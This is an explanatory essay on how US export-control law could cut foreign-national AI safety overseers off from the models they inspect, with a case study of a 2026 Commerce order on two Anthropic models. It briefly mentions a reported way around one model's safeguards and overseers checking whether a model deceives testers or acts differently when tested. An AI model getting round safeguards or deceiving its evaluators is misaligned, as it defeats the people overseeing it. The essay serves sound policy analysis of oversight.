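# Export controls and foreign-national AI safety staff: how a host state could bar overseers from the models they oversee

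## What is a deemed export, and how could it reach AI safety staff?

Export controls are laws that require people to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to other countries. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, list weapons, nuclear materials and technology, and "dual-use" items among the exports the United States restricts. Dual-use items are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for these items, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

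Know-how is harder to control than goods because a foreigner can acquire it without anything crossing a border. An engineer who explains a design to a visitor from abroad shares much the same information as one who mails the drawings overseas. US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, usually called a deemed export. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* page, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

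That reasoning applies to overseers at least as well as to researchers. Suppose several governments jointly ran a frontier AI lab and appointed a safety authority, staffed by people from the member states, with the power to inspect the lab's models and order a halt. Nobody has built such a lab, but if one opened in the United States, most of its overseers would probably be foreigners, and their job would be to closely examine technology that may be controlled. The United States restricted foreigners' access to AI models in June 2026, so such limits are no longer hypothetical.

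Congress wrote the export control rules with rival militaries in mind, not inspectors. Counsel Stack's *Statement of policy* reproduces the section of the US Code that sets out the aims of export control, and the first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, "only to the extent necessary". Later paragraphs of the same section, available on the government's publication site GovInfo, call multilateral controls the most effective kind and say that unilateral ones should protect specific US security and foreign policy interests. So if the EAR did shut out a safety authority, it would most likely be a side effect. That effect could still be large, and a host state that wanted to remove the overseers could use the existing rules to do it.

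### Seven overseers in California

The following example makes the rules easier to test. Several states jointly own a lab in California. Its safety authority has seven members, and an order to halt needs five votes. The members are:

- a US citizen;
- a Chinese-born permanent resident of the United States;
- a British citizen on a visa;
- a Canadian citizen who was born in Iran and still holds Iranian citizenship;
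- an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain;
- a Chinese citizen on a visa;
- a French official.

The French official works from Paris. The other six work at the lab.

Before a training run, the safety staff would read the plan and the code. During the run, they would follow the logs and test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model partway through training. Afterwards, they would try to get the finished model to show dangerous abilities, look for signs that it behaves differently when it is being tested, and question the engineers who built it. They could do some of this work through a chat window, but they would need the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if they wanted to retrain the model slightly or trace what happens inside it.

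The case for access is that a halt is expensive, and the lab's managers will usually have reasons to think it unnecessary. A member who has seen only the managers' summary has to rely on the lab's assessment of itself when voting. How much access is enough is debatable, and perhaps much of the oversight could rely on test results and documents. But somebody has to be able to check that the results are reported honestly, and that person needs to choose what to look at.

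The voting rule makes the authority to order a halt easy to lose. If three members lose their access and stop voting, the remaining four cannot order a halt even when they all agree. Because the lab carries on by default, every exclusion makes a halt less likely.

### The order of questions

BIS's *Part 732*, which guides exporters through the rest of the EAR, bases its analysis of a transaction on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. A lab in California that wants to show its unpublished training code to a member of the authority would go through roughly the following steps.

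1. **Is the code subject to the EAR?** Almost everything on US soil is. An exporter inside the country has two main ways out. Another agency may have exclusive jurisdiction, as the State Department has over weapons on its munitions list, or the technology or software may already be public. All seven members can read a paper that the lab has published. The training code is neither public nor (one assumes) a munition, so the lab goes on to the next question. Being subject to the EAR does not yet mean that the lab needs a licence.

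2. **How does the lab classify it?** The Commerce Control List gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and that number determines the licence requirements. Anything subject to the EAR but absent from the list goes into a residual class, EAR99. The lab may classify its own code or ask BIS to do it, and BIS has a duty to answer. A lab that gets the answer wrong still needs whatever licence the right answer would have required. Model weights have a list entry of their own, ECCN 4E091, and how far that entry binds anybody today is a separate question.

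3. **Where is it going?** The ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The lab looks up those reasons against the destination on a table called the Country Chart, and an "X" in the cell means that it needs a licence. (A few entries bypass the chart and state their own destinations.) In a deemed export the code goes nowhere, so the foreign person's country stands in for the destination. The same file on the same screen can therefore need a licence for one member and none for the colleague in the next chair.

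4. **Who will receive it, and for what?** Several further prohibitions cover particular recipients, uses and embargoed countries, and they apply even to EAR99 items. An item's absence from the control list is therefore no guarantee that the lab may show it to everybody.

5. **Does a licence exception apply?** A licence exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence when certain conditions hold. Exceptions can lift requirements that come from the control list and the chart. They generally cannot lift the ones in the fourth step. If no exception fits, the lab has to apply for a licence and wait.

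### What counts as an export, and who counts as foreign

BIS's *Part 734* defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term covers any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", including carrying it out on a laptop. It also covers a lab sharing technology or source code with a foreign person on US soil, although sharing object code there does not count. This second kind is the deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) repeat the definition for applicants.

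BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation or upkeep of an item. Technology can take any form, including a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking. Source code is the program as programmers write it. Object code is the compiled version a machine can execute.

A release can happen in two ways. A foreign person may inspect an item, by eye or otherwise, in a way that reveals technology or source code, or people may exchange technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing. An inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code, so a member who walks past racks of servers has probably learned nothing that the EAR control. But reading training code over an engineer's shoulder is enough, even if no copy changes hands.

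The second branch is awkward for a body that decides by discussion. Suppose the US citizen on the authority studies the training code, finds a flaw and explains it to the British member. If the explanation contains controlled technology, that conversation is a deemed export to a British national. Members without access might formally keep their votes, but their colleagues could not freely tell them what they were voting on.

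The rules also cover passwords. If the lab would need a licence to show somebody a file, it needs comparable permission to give that person the password when it knows that a release will follow. A person who uses a password to open the file for himself needs permission to the same extent, since BIS counts a release "to yourself". Under BIS's conditions for unclassified data with end-to-end encryption, being able to access the encrypted file is not in itself a release. The US citizen could fly to Paris with the code encrypted this way on a laptop, but those conditions would not cover decrypting it there for the French official.

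A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or a release in one foreign country to a national of a different one. If the French official receives controlled code and forwards it to a colleague in Brussels, she has reexported it. If she shows it to a Belgian colleague in her own office, that is a deemed reexport. BIS exempts some releases that organisations outside the United States make to their own regular employees. Part 734 has no matching exemption for releases to employees inside the United States, so the California lab cannot rely on the members being its staff.

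BIS treats an individual as a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. Birthplace does not matter, and BIS's *Deemed exports* page confirms that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The seven members therefore fall into the following groups.

| Member | Foreign person? | Showing this member controlled source code is |
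|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | not an export, while both sides are in the United States |
| Chinese-born US permanent resident | No | not an export, while both sides are in the United States |
| British citizen on a visa | Yes | a deemed export |
| Canadian and Iranian citizen | Yes | a deemed export |
| Indian citizen, permanent resident of Britain | Yes | a deemed export |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | Yes | a deemed export |
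| French official in Paris | Yes | an ordinary export |

Five of the seven are foreign persons. Whether each of them needs a licence depends on the item and on the country that BIS assigns to that person, so the lab has to check all five for each kind of item it wants to show. The French official is slightly worse off in one respect, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. Compiled software that the lab could let a foreign colleague use in California is still an export when the lab sends it to Paris.

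### The lab applies, not the overseer

Under the EAR, the lab must obtain any licence needed to share controlled technology with a foreign member of the authority, who does not apply for it herself as she did for her visa. BIS's *Deemed Exports* page describes a deemed export as an informal name for the obligation to get a licence before releasing controlled technology to a foreign person. That obligation falls on whoever releases the technology, which makes the lab the exporter here. Under BIS's *Part 758*, the exporter must work out whether it needs a licence and must obtain it. In its answers to common questions, BIS likewise says that US entities must apply when they intend to transfer technology that would need a licence for the recipient's home country.

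As a partial way around this, a foreign party to an export can take over the duty in writing, and its agent in the United States then becomes the exporter. BIS wrote this arrangement with freight forwarders and outgoing goods in mind. It might suit a French ministry that wants files sent to Paris, but it probably could not cover a British member reading a screen in California.

The members must still follow the rules, because everyone who takes part in a transaction has to comply with the EAR. Under BIS's published conditions for deemed export licences, the applicant tells the foreign national in writing what the licence requires. The foreign national then certifies that he or she will not pass the technology on without BIS's authorisation where the EAR require it. This is a routine confidentiality promise for an ordinary employee, but someone sent by a government to watch the lab on its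 behalf could examine a model closely and then have to ask BIS before reporting the technical details home.

The larger problem is that the lab applies on behalf of people who can stop its work. It chooses when to file, how to describe the technology and how hard to press if BIS hesitates. This can go wrong even if the lab acts in good faith. The lab is responsible for any unlicensed release, so a cautious lawyer will tend to advise showing the foreign members less, and nothing in the definitions gives the lab a reason to show them more.

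### The authority itself may be a foreign person

The definition of a foreign person covers organisations as well as individuals, and it expressly names international organisations. It includes any company, association or other group "not incorporated in the United States or organized to do business" there, "as well as international organizations", foreign governments and their agencies. The statute, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, uses the same words, so this coverage does not depend on BIS's drafting alone.

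Whether the authority is itself a foreign person therefore depends on its legal form. If it is a department of a company incorporated in California, it is not a separate foreign entity, and the lab can assess its members individually, as in the table. A separate non-profit incorporated in the United States would probably be treated the same way. If the member states create the authority by treaty as an international organisation, it is a foreign person. An office in California would not change that, because the incorporation test applies to companies and groups, and the definition lists international organisations separately.

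This could affect even the US citizen. BIS says that sending technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, and on that reading the lab may show her anything it chooses. But an organisation can receive things only through people. If the lab gives her the training code for the authority's use, and she stores it on the authority's servers, the lab has arguably transferred it to the authority, which is foreign. The definitions do not settle which reading is right. They also do not make clear which country such an export would go to, because an international organisation has no citizenship or permanent residence.

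The status might help. BIS lists a licence exception called Governments and International Organizations, so a treaty body could conceivably qualify for a permission that seven individuals could not. That depends on the exception's conditions and on whether it covers the technology the lab would be showing.

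## Are model weights controlled technology?

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created one in January 2025, ECCN 4E091. The entry lasted until 19 November 2026, but the Bureau never enforced it. Closed weights on US soil are still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), like almost everything else there. A lab that wants to give its foreign overseers a copy therefore has to work out what kind of item weights are and which of the remaining rules could apply to them.

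### Technology, source code or object code

Whether weights count as object code or technology matters because the deemed export rule excludes object code. If weights are object code, copying them to the British member's computer in California is not an export, even if they are on the control list, but if they are technology, the same act is a deemed export to Britain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) amended the parts of the EAR that contain these definitions years before frontier language models existed, and weights do not fit neatly into any of them.

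Source code is the category that fits model weights worst. The lab's training code and the script that loads the finished model are source code, but people don't write the weights, and a weights file contains no instructions.

Model weights do not seem to fit the EAR's concept of object code, which is something executable that comes from compiling source code. A weights file does not run. Another program reads the numbers and does arithmetic with them, and the numbers come mostly from the training data. The argument for object code is that training resembles compiling. People write code, computers work on it for months, and the result is a file that machines can use and people cannot read. BIS also described AI models as "software programs" in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule. A lab could make the argument somewhat stronger by packaging the weights and the code that runs them as one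 compiled application, but it would then have to persuade BIS that the packaging changes how the weights are classified.

That leaves technology, which covers information necessary for producing or using an item. Weights are information, and nobody can make a working copy of the model without them. BIS seems to have taken this view. It classified weights under ECCN 4E091, in which the E means technology; software has a D. It also exempted some deemed exports of weights from the licence requirement. That exemption would have been unnecessary if weights were object code, because releasing object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

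So weights are probably technology, although the best evidence for this is the design of a rule that BIS has since withdrawn. A cautious lab would assume it. One oddity remains, which is that an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. A member who scrolls through billions of numbers on a screen has learned practically nothing, so the release would more plausibly happen when she receives the file. (Whether she receives anything by merely using the model is a separate dispute.)

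### What ECCN 4E091 covered

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* described the AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions on weights as the first of their kind. BIS justified them by saying that nobody can use a model without its weights, even with the architecture and supporting code, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the model's safeguards. It also said that weights are easy to copy, so one leak could be impossible to reverse.

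The entry covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values it learns in training, if the training took 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS chose computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

The entry did not cover published weights, or models made by training published weights a little further, with an allowance of at least 2×10^25 additional operations. BIS also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, so the effective threshold could rise. If the best published model had taken 3×10^26 operations to train, for example, a closed model trained with 2×10^26 would have been exempt despite exceeding the nominal limit. This exclusion had no effect at first, because BIS knew of no published model above 10^26 in January 2025. It would have done little for a frontier lab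 later either, because the models its overseers most need to examine are more capable than any published model.

The threshold would have applied awkwardly to checkpoints from a single training run. In a run of 4×10^26 operations, a checkpoint saved a fifth of the way through has taken 0.8×10^26 operations and falls below the threshold, while one saved halfway through is well above it. On a literal reading, foreign overseers could have received the early checkpoints freely but would have needed permission for the later, more capable ones.

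Above the threshold, the lab needed a licence for every destination in the world. The rule listed eighteen allies alongside the United States:

- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan;
- Canada;
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

For all other countries, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. The preamble is inconsistent about the listed allies. One passage applies the presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights, but a more detailed passage gives those allies a presumption of approval. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* followed the more detailed passage, which is probably what BIS meant.

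A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let exporters send weights to many organisations from the listed countries if the recipients met security conditions. BIS made it the only exception available for 4E091. Exporters therefore could not send the weights themselves under the exception for governments and international organisations, which might otherwise have helped an authority set up by treaty.

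The rule also covered weights trained abroad. If a data centre outside the United States used advanced chips subject to the EAR, any weights it produced above the threshold became subject to the EAR too, and remained so even after further training on other hardware. BIS reasoned that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology, and that a stolen model is equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

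### Would the overseers have been exempt?

The worldwide licence requirement had an exemption for some deemed exports. BIS said it covered employees of entities that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or a listed ally. The National Law Review gives the narrower wording "permanent regular employees". Under either wording, the exemption depended on the employer rather than the employee's nationality, so a Chinese engineer at a US AI company could have qualified, but a British researcher at an Indian institute would not have.

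For the authority in California, the answer would have depended on who employed its members.

| Employer | Would the exemption have covered a release of weights in California? |
|---|---|
| The California lab | Probably, whatever the member's nationality |
| A treaty organisation with headquarters in California | On a literal reading, yes, but BIS never had to decide |
| The British, Canadian or French government | Perhaps, if a government counts as an entity with headquarters |
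| The Indian or Chinese government | No, and BIS would have presumed denial of a licence |

The words "permanent" and "regular" would have caused problems for officials on loan. An inspector whose ministry lends her to the authority for two years is arguably still the ministry's employee, and is hard to describe as a permanent employee of any organization in California. International bodies often want this kind of rotation because staff who expect to stay permanently may become too close to the people they inspect.

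The treaty organisation is the hardest case. An organisation based in California is literally an entity headquartered in the United States, but it is also a foreign person under the EAR and has no parent company. If China were a member state, BIS might have been reluctant to treat the organisation like a US firm. The exemption also applied to releases to employees, and it is unclear whether the exemption would have let the lab transfer the weights to the organisation itself, for instance by putting them on the organisation's servers.

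This created a bad incentive, because the surest way for overseers to qualify was to join the lab's payroll, which would tend to make them less independent. Members who stayed independent of the lab by remaining with their home governments would have had weaker claims to see the weights, and members from outside the allied group would have had none.

The exemption lifted only the worldwide requirement, so a member who qualified could still have been subject to a separate anti-terrorism control on Iran, Syria and North Korea. The lab would have had to establish that BIS treated the Canadian and Iranian citizen as Canadian. Sending the weights to the French official in Paris was an ordinary export, which the exemption did not cover, so the lab would have needed the new licence exception or a licence.

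### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule before its formal rescission. But a press release does not amend a regulation, so an entry stays in the EAR until the government publishes a rule removing it.

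This is why sources from the following eighteen months disagree about whether 4E091 was in force. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, wrote that BIS had "rescinded" the rule. The Mondaq article uses the same verb in its title, but its text reports only a plan to rescind. BIS was not enforcing the rule, but the entry was still in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. For a lab with foreign inspectors, the low-risk decision would often have been to deny them access to the weights anyway.

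The formal rescission was slow. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The government's earlier notice of that rule referred to rescinding "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, so a rescission would not necessarily include 4E091.

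Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's resulting decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, concerned the procedure Commerce had to follow and still described the rescission as something Commerce had planned. A GAO decision cannot delete an entry from the control list.

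The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the control on model weights in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that nobody ever enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the deletions, which include ECCN 4E091, the provision on weights trained abroad and the accompanying licence exception.

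The new rule mostly covers chips and data centres, and its summary includes no replacement control on weights. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and may still revise the rule, but this does not delay the rescission.

### Published weights and fundamental research

A lab could avoid the remaining rules if its weights were not subject to the EAR. Part 734 excludes technology and software that are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Weights that anyone may download and redistribute meet that test, but weights that the lab shows to seven overseers in confidence or supplies to a hundred customers under contract do not.

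The lab could take its weights outside the EAR by publishing them, but that would be an odd way to help a safety authority that may be examining the model because it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. BIS recognised in 2025 that open weights let governments and independent researchers assess the risks for themselves. It expected the benefits of closed weights to go to the original developer, those who negotiate with developers or deployers, and thieves. An outside inspector therefore has to negotiate with the developer or a deployer.

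Part 734 also excludes the results of fundamental research if they are intended for publication. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Universities rely heavily on this exclusion. It does not cover a company that keeps its weights secret from competitors and foreign intelligence services, because the work is not fundamental research and the weights are not intended for publication.

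The case is less clear if a lab says it hopes to publish the weights once the authority has finished its tests. If publication depends on the tests, the lab has not yet committed to publishing, and the overseers need access before that decision. The lab's claim that it intends to publish would be weakest while the overseers were looking for reasons not to publish.

The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not the controlled material needed to do it. If the Indian member wants to study whether the model deceives its testers and publish her findings, her paper could well qualify, but that would not entitle her to the closed weights she needs for the study.

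### What can still restrict closed weights

Now that 4E091 is gone, closed weights probably fall into the residual class EAR99, for which exporters usually need no licence. The lab could probably give a copy of its weights to the British or Indian member without applying to BIS, and might be able to give one to the Chinese member too. This assumes that no other entry covers the weights and that the end-use rules do not apply.

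Some entries on the control list come close to covering model weights. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the entries for advanced chips and computers still cover "associated software and technology". But training a model on a chip does not make the model technology for making chips. Interviews with the lab's engineers carry more risk, since a question about why a training run failed could lead to details of how the hardware works. The list also covers technology for developing intrusion software, a kind of hacking tool. A general-purpose model that can write such tools does not easily fit that description, but working attack code from the authority's own tests might be closer to it.

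The end-use rules are a larger obstacle because they also apply to EAR99 items. They concern what the recipient will do with an item, such as help build weapons of mass destruction or support a military intelligence agency. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement about model training. According to Mondaq, BIS warned that providing advanced chips to data centres that train models for companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, was a red flag for those end uses. BIS was addressing cloud computing rather than inspectors, but a lab with a Chinese overseer would face a similar question about where her findings go. A safety authority should report on whether a model can help design a weapon, and such a report would also interest a military intelligence agency.

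BIS or Commerce can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for specified transactions even if the control list would not. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule allows such letters for chips that could end up in restricted data centres. Other parts of the EAR allow them for other end uses. Commerce used one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

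This limits how much the removal of 4E091 helps a lab with foreign overseers. The old entry was strict, but the lab could read it in advance, calculate when a training run would cross the threshold, check which countries were on the allied list and arrange its employment contracts to fit the exemption. It cannot plan this way for a letter, because it learns the terms only when the letter arrives.

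## What happened when the United States restricted foreign access to frontier models in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later. In September the British government's AI testing body did not get a new Anthropic model, and news outlets then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models from the testing body. Both episodes affected foreigners who test or study frontier models, though neither involved a jointly run lab.

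### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. After the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

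Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and expressly included deemed exports (News Times, 2026, republishing a Bloomberg report). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

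The June letter was broader than the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted some employees and treated allies more leniently than other countries. The letter applied equally to British and Chinese citizens. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq describes the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models would be diverted in this way, according to Dawn's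 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The second authority fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

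A letter like this would stop the safety authority in California from ordering a halt. The lab would need a licence for each of the authority's five foreign members to examine the model. If those five stopped voting because they could no longer examine it, the authority would have only two of the five votes it needs.

### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, and Outlook Business reported that early users also kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview.

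Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says the 90-minute figure comes from an earlier phone call, in which officials asked it to take down Fable 5. The source's account fits better with Anthropic's statement that the order took effect immediately. Either way, the company had too little time to build a nationality check, and mistakes could have led to penalties, which PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes in its summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

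A jointly run lab would not face this problem with its overseers. It would know the nationalities of all seven, so it could comply within minutes by closing five accounts. The training run would continue, and the lab's customers might not notice.

### No review by other agencies

The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from those departments, and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

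Kessler said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said this was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the government had offered no official explanation by 18 June, when House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking what analysis officials had done.

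An anonymous administration official told Fox Business that the department acted because Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem. The source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had never refused to fix anything. Little public evidence supports either account.

The lack of review by other departments would matter more for a safety authority than it did for Anthropic. If several governments had set up the authority by treaty, the State Department would be most likely to warn that excluding the authority's members would break a promise to allies, but Commerce could send the letter without consulting State. Other departments would scrutinise a licence application for one British overseer more closely than the letter that made the licence necessary.

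### What Commerce withdrew, and when

Commerce removed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for certain recipients. The exemption, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), covered entities named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce approved more than 100 institutions, all of them American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

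In the second step, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Spencer Fane. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also reported that the department had cleared both at the same time. The table shows when Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign persons access.

| Recipient and model | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
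|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign employees, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign employees of the named institutions, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign employees of the named institutions, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All other foreign persons, either model | Yes | Yes | No |

As the middle column shows, for four days a foreign researcher at Anthropic needed a licence to use the version with more safeguards but not the one with fewer. Lutnick had left Fable 5 out of the letter of 26 June, perhaps because talks about it were still going on.

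Commerce withdrew the whole licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Accounts of the 30 June letter support Anthropic's statement that the controls had been "lifted". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote instead that they had been "relaxed", and S&P Global wrote in July that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction.

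But the withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides no hearing or appeal.

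Access to Mythos 5 also remained narrower than the law required after the licence requirement ended, and the government continued to influence who got it. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including some abroad. On 1 July the company added a notice that access to both models was restored, but it did not specify whether this included the foreign partners.

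An exemption like the one of 26 June would restore access for any overseer in California who was on the lab's payroll, including the Chinese citizen. It would not cover overseers employed by their home governments unless Commerce agreed to add those governments or the authority to the list. The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured overseers who worked for the lab.

A safety authority that lost access might not get it back as quickly as in June, when access returned within three weeks. Anthropic had customers all over the world who wanted the model, and Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Several outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry, although The Next Web treats this as analysis rather than an official explanation. If the government had excluded only a few inspectors, no customers would have complained,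 and the lab would have had less reason to lobby for people who could stop its work.

### Did the order disrupt safety work?

The restrictions probably barred some foreign-national safety staff from the models they oversaw, but there is little direct evidence. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Outlook Business cited multiple reports that the shutdown affected some of the company's staff. For two weeks, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a British safety researcher use Mythos 5, and for 18 days it would have needed one to let her use Fable 5.

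Anthropic did not say in its two statements how many safety staff lost access, whether any projects stopped or whether it applied for licences. The statements do show that some safety work continued. During the suspension, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic did not say whether foreign employees helped. If they did not, their American colleagues may have taken over, or the work may have suffered in ways outsiders would not see.

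The order could also have affected testers outside the company. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. As a British government body, AISI was a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it test those safeguards again. In its account of the suspension, Anthropic says that CAISI tested the new safeguards but does not mention AISI. One would expect that omission if the order kept AISI out, but it could have other explanations.

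Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Fortune, 2026). Another commentator speculated that people worried about AI risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Commerce withdrew the order before there was much time to test either guess.

### The British institute and Mythos 5.1

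Foreign testers had a different problem in September. AISI tests advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It is weaker than the imagined authority in California because it can advise a developer but cannot order a halt.

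Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. Both sides have effectively confirmed this. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

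The reason is less certain. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro also noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

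But the institute had not lost access to every American model. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, then the most powerful model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, the previous week, before its public release.

### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

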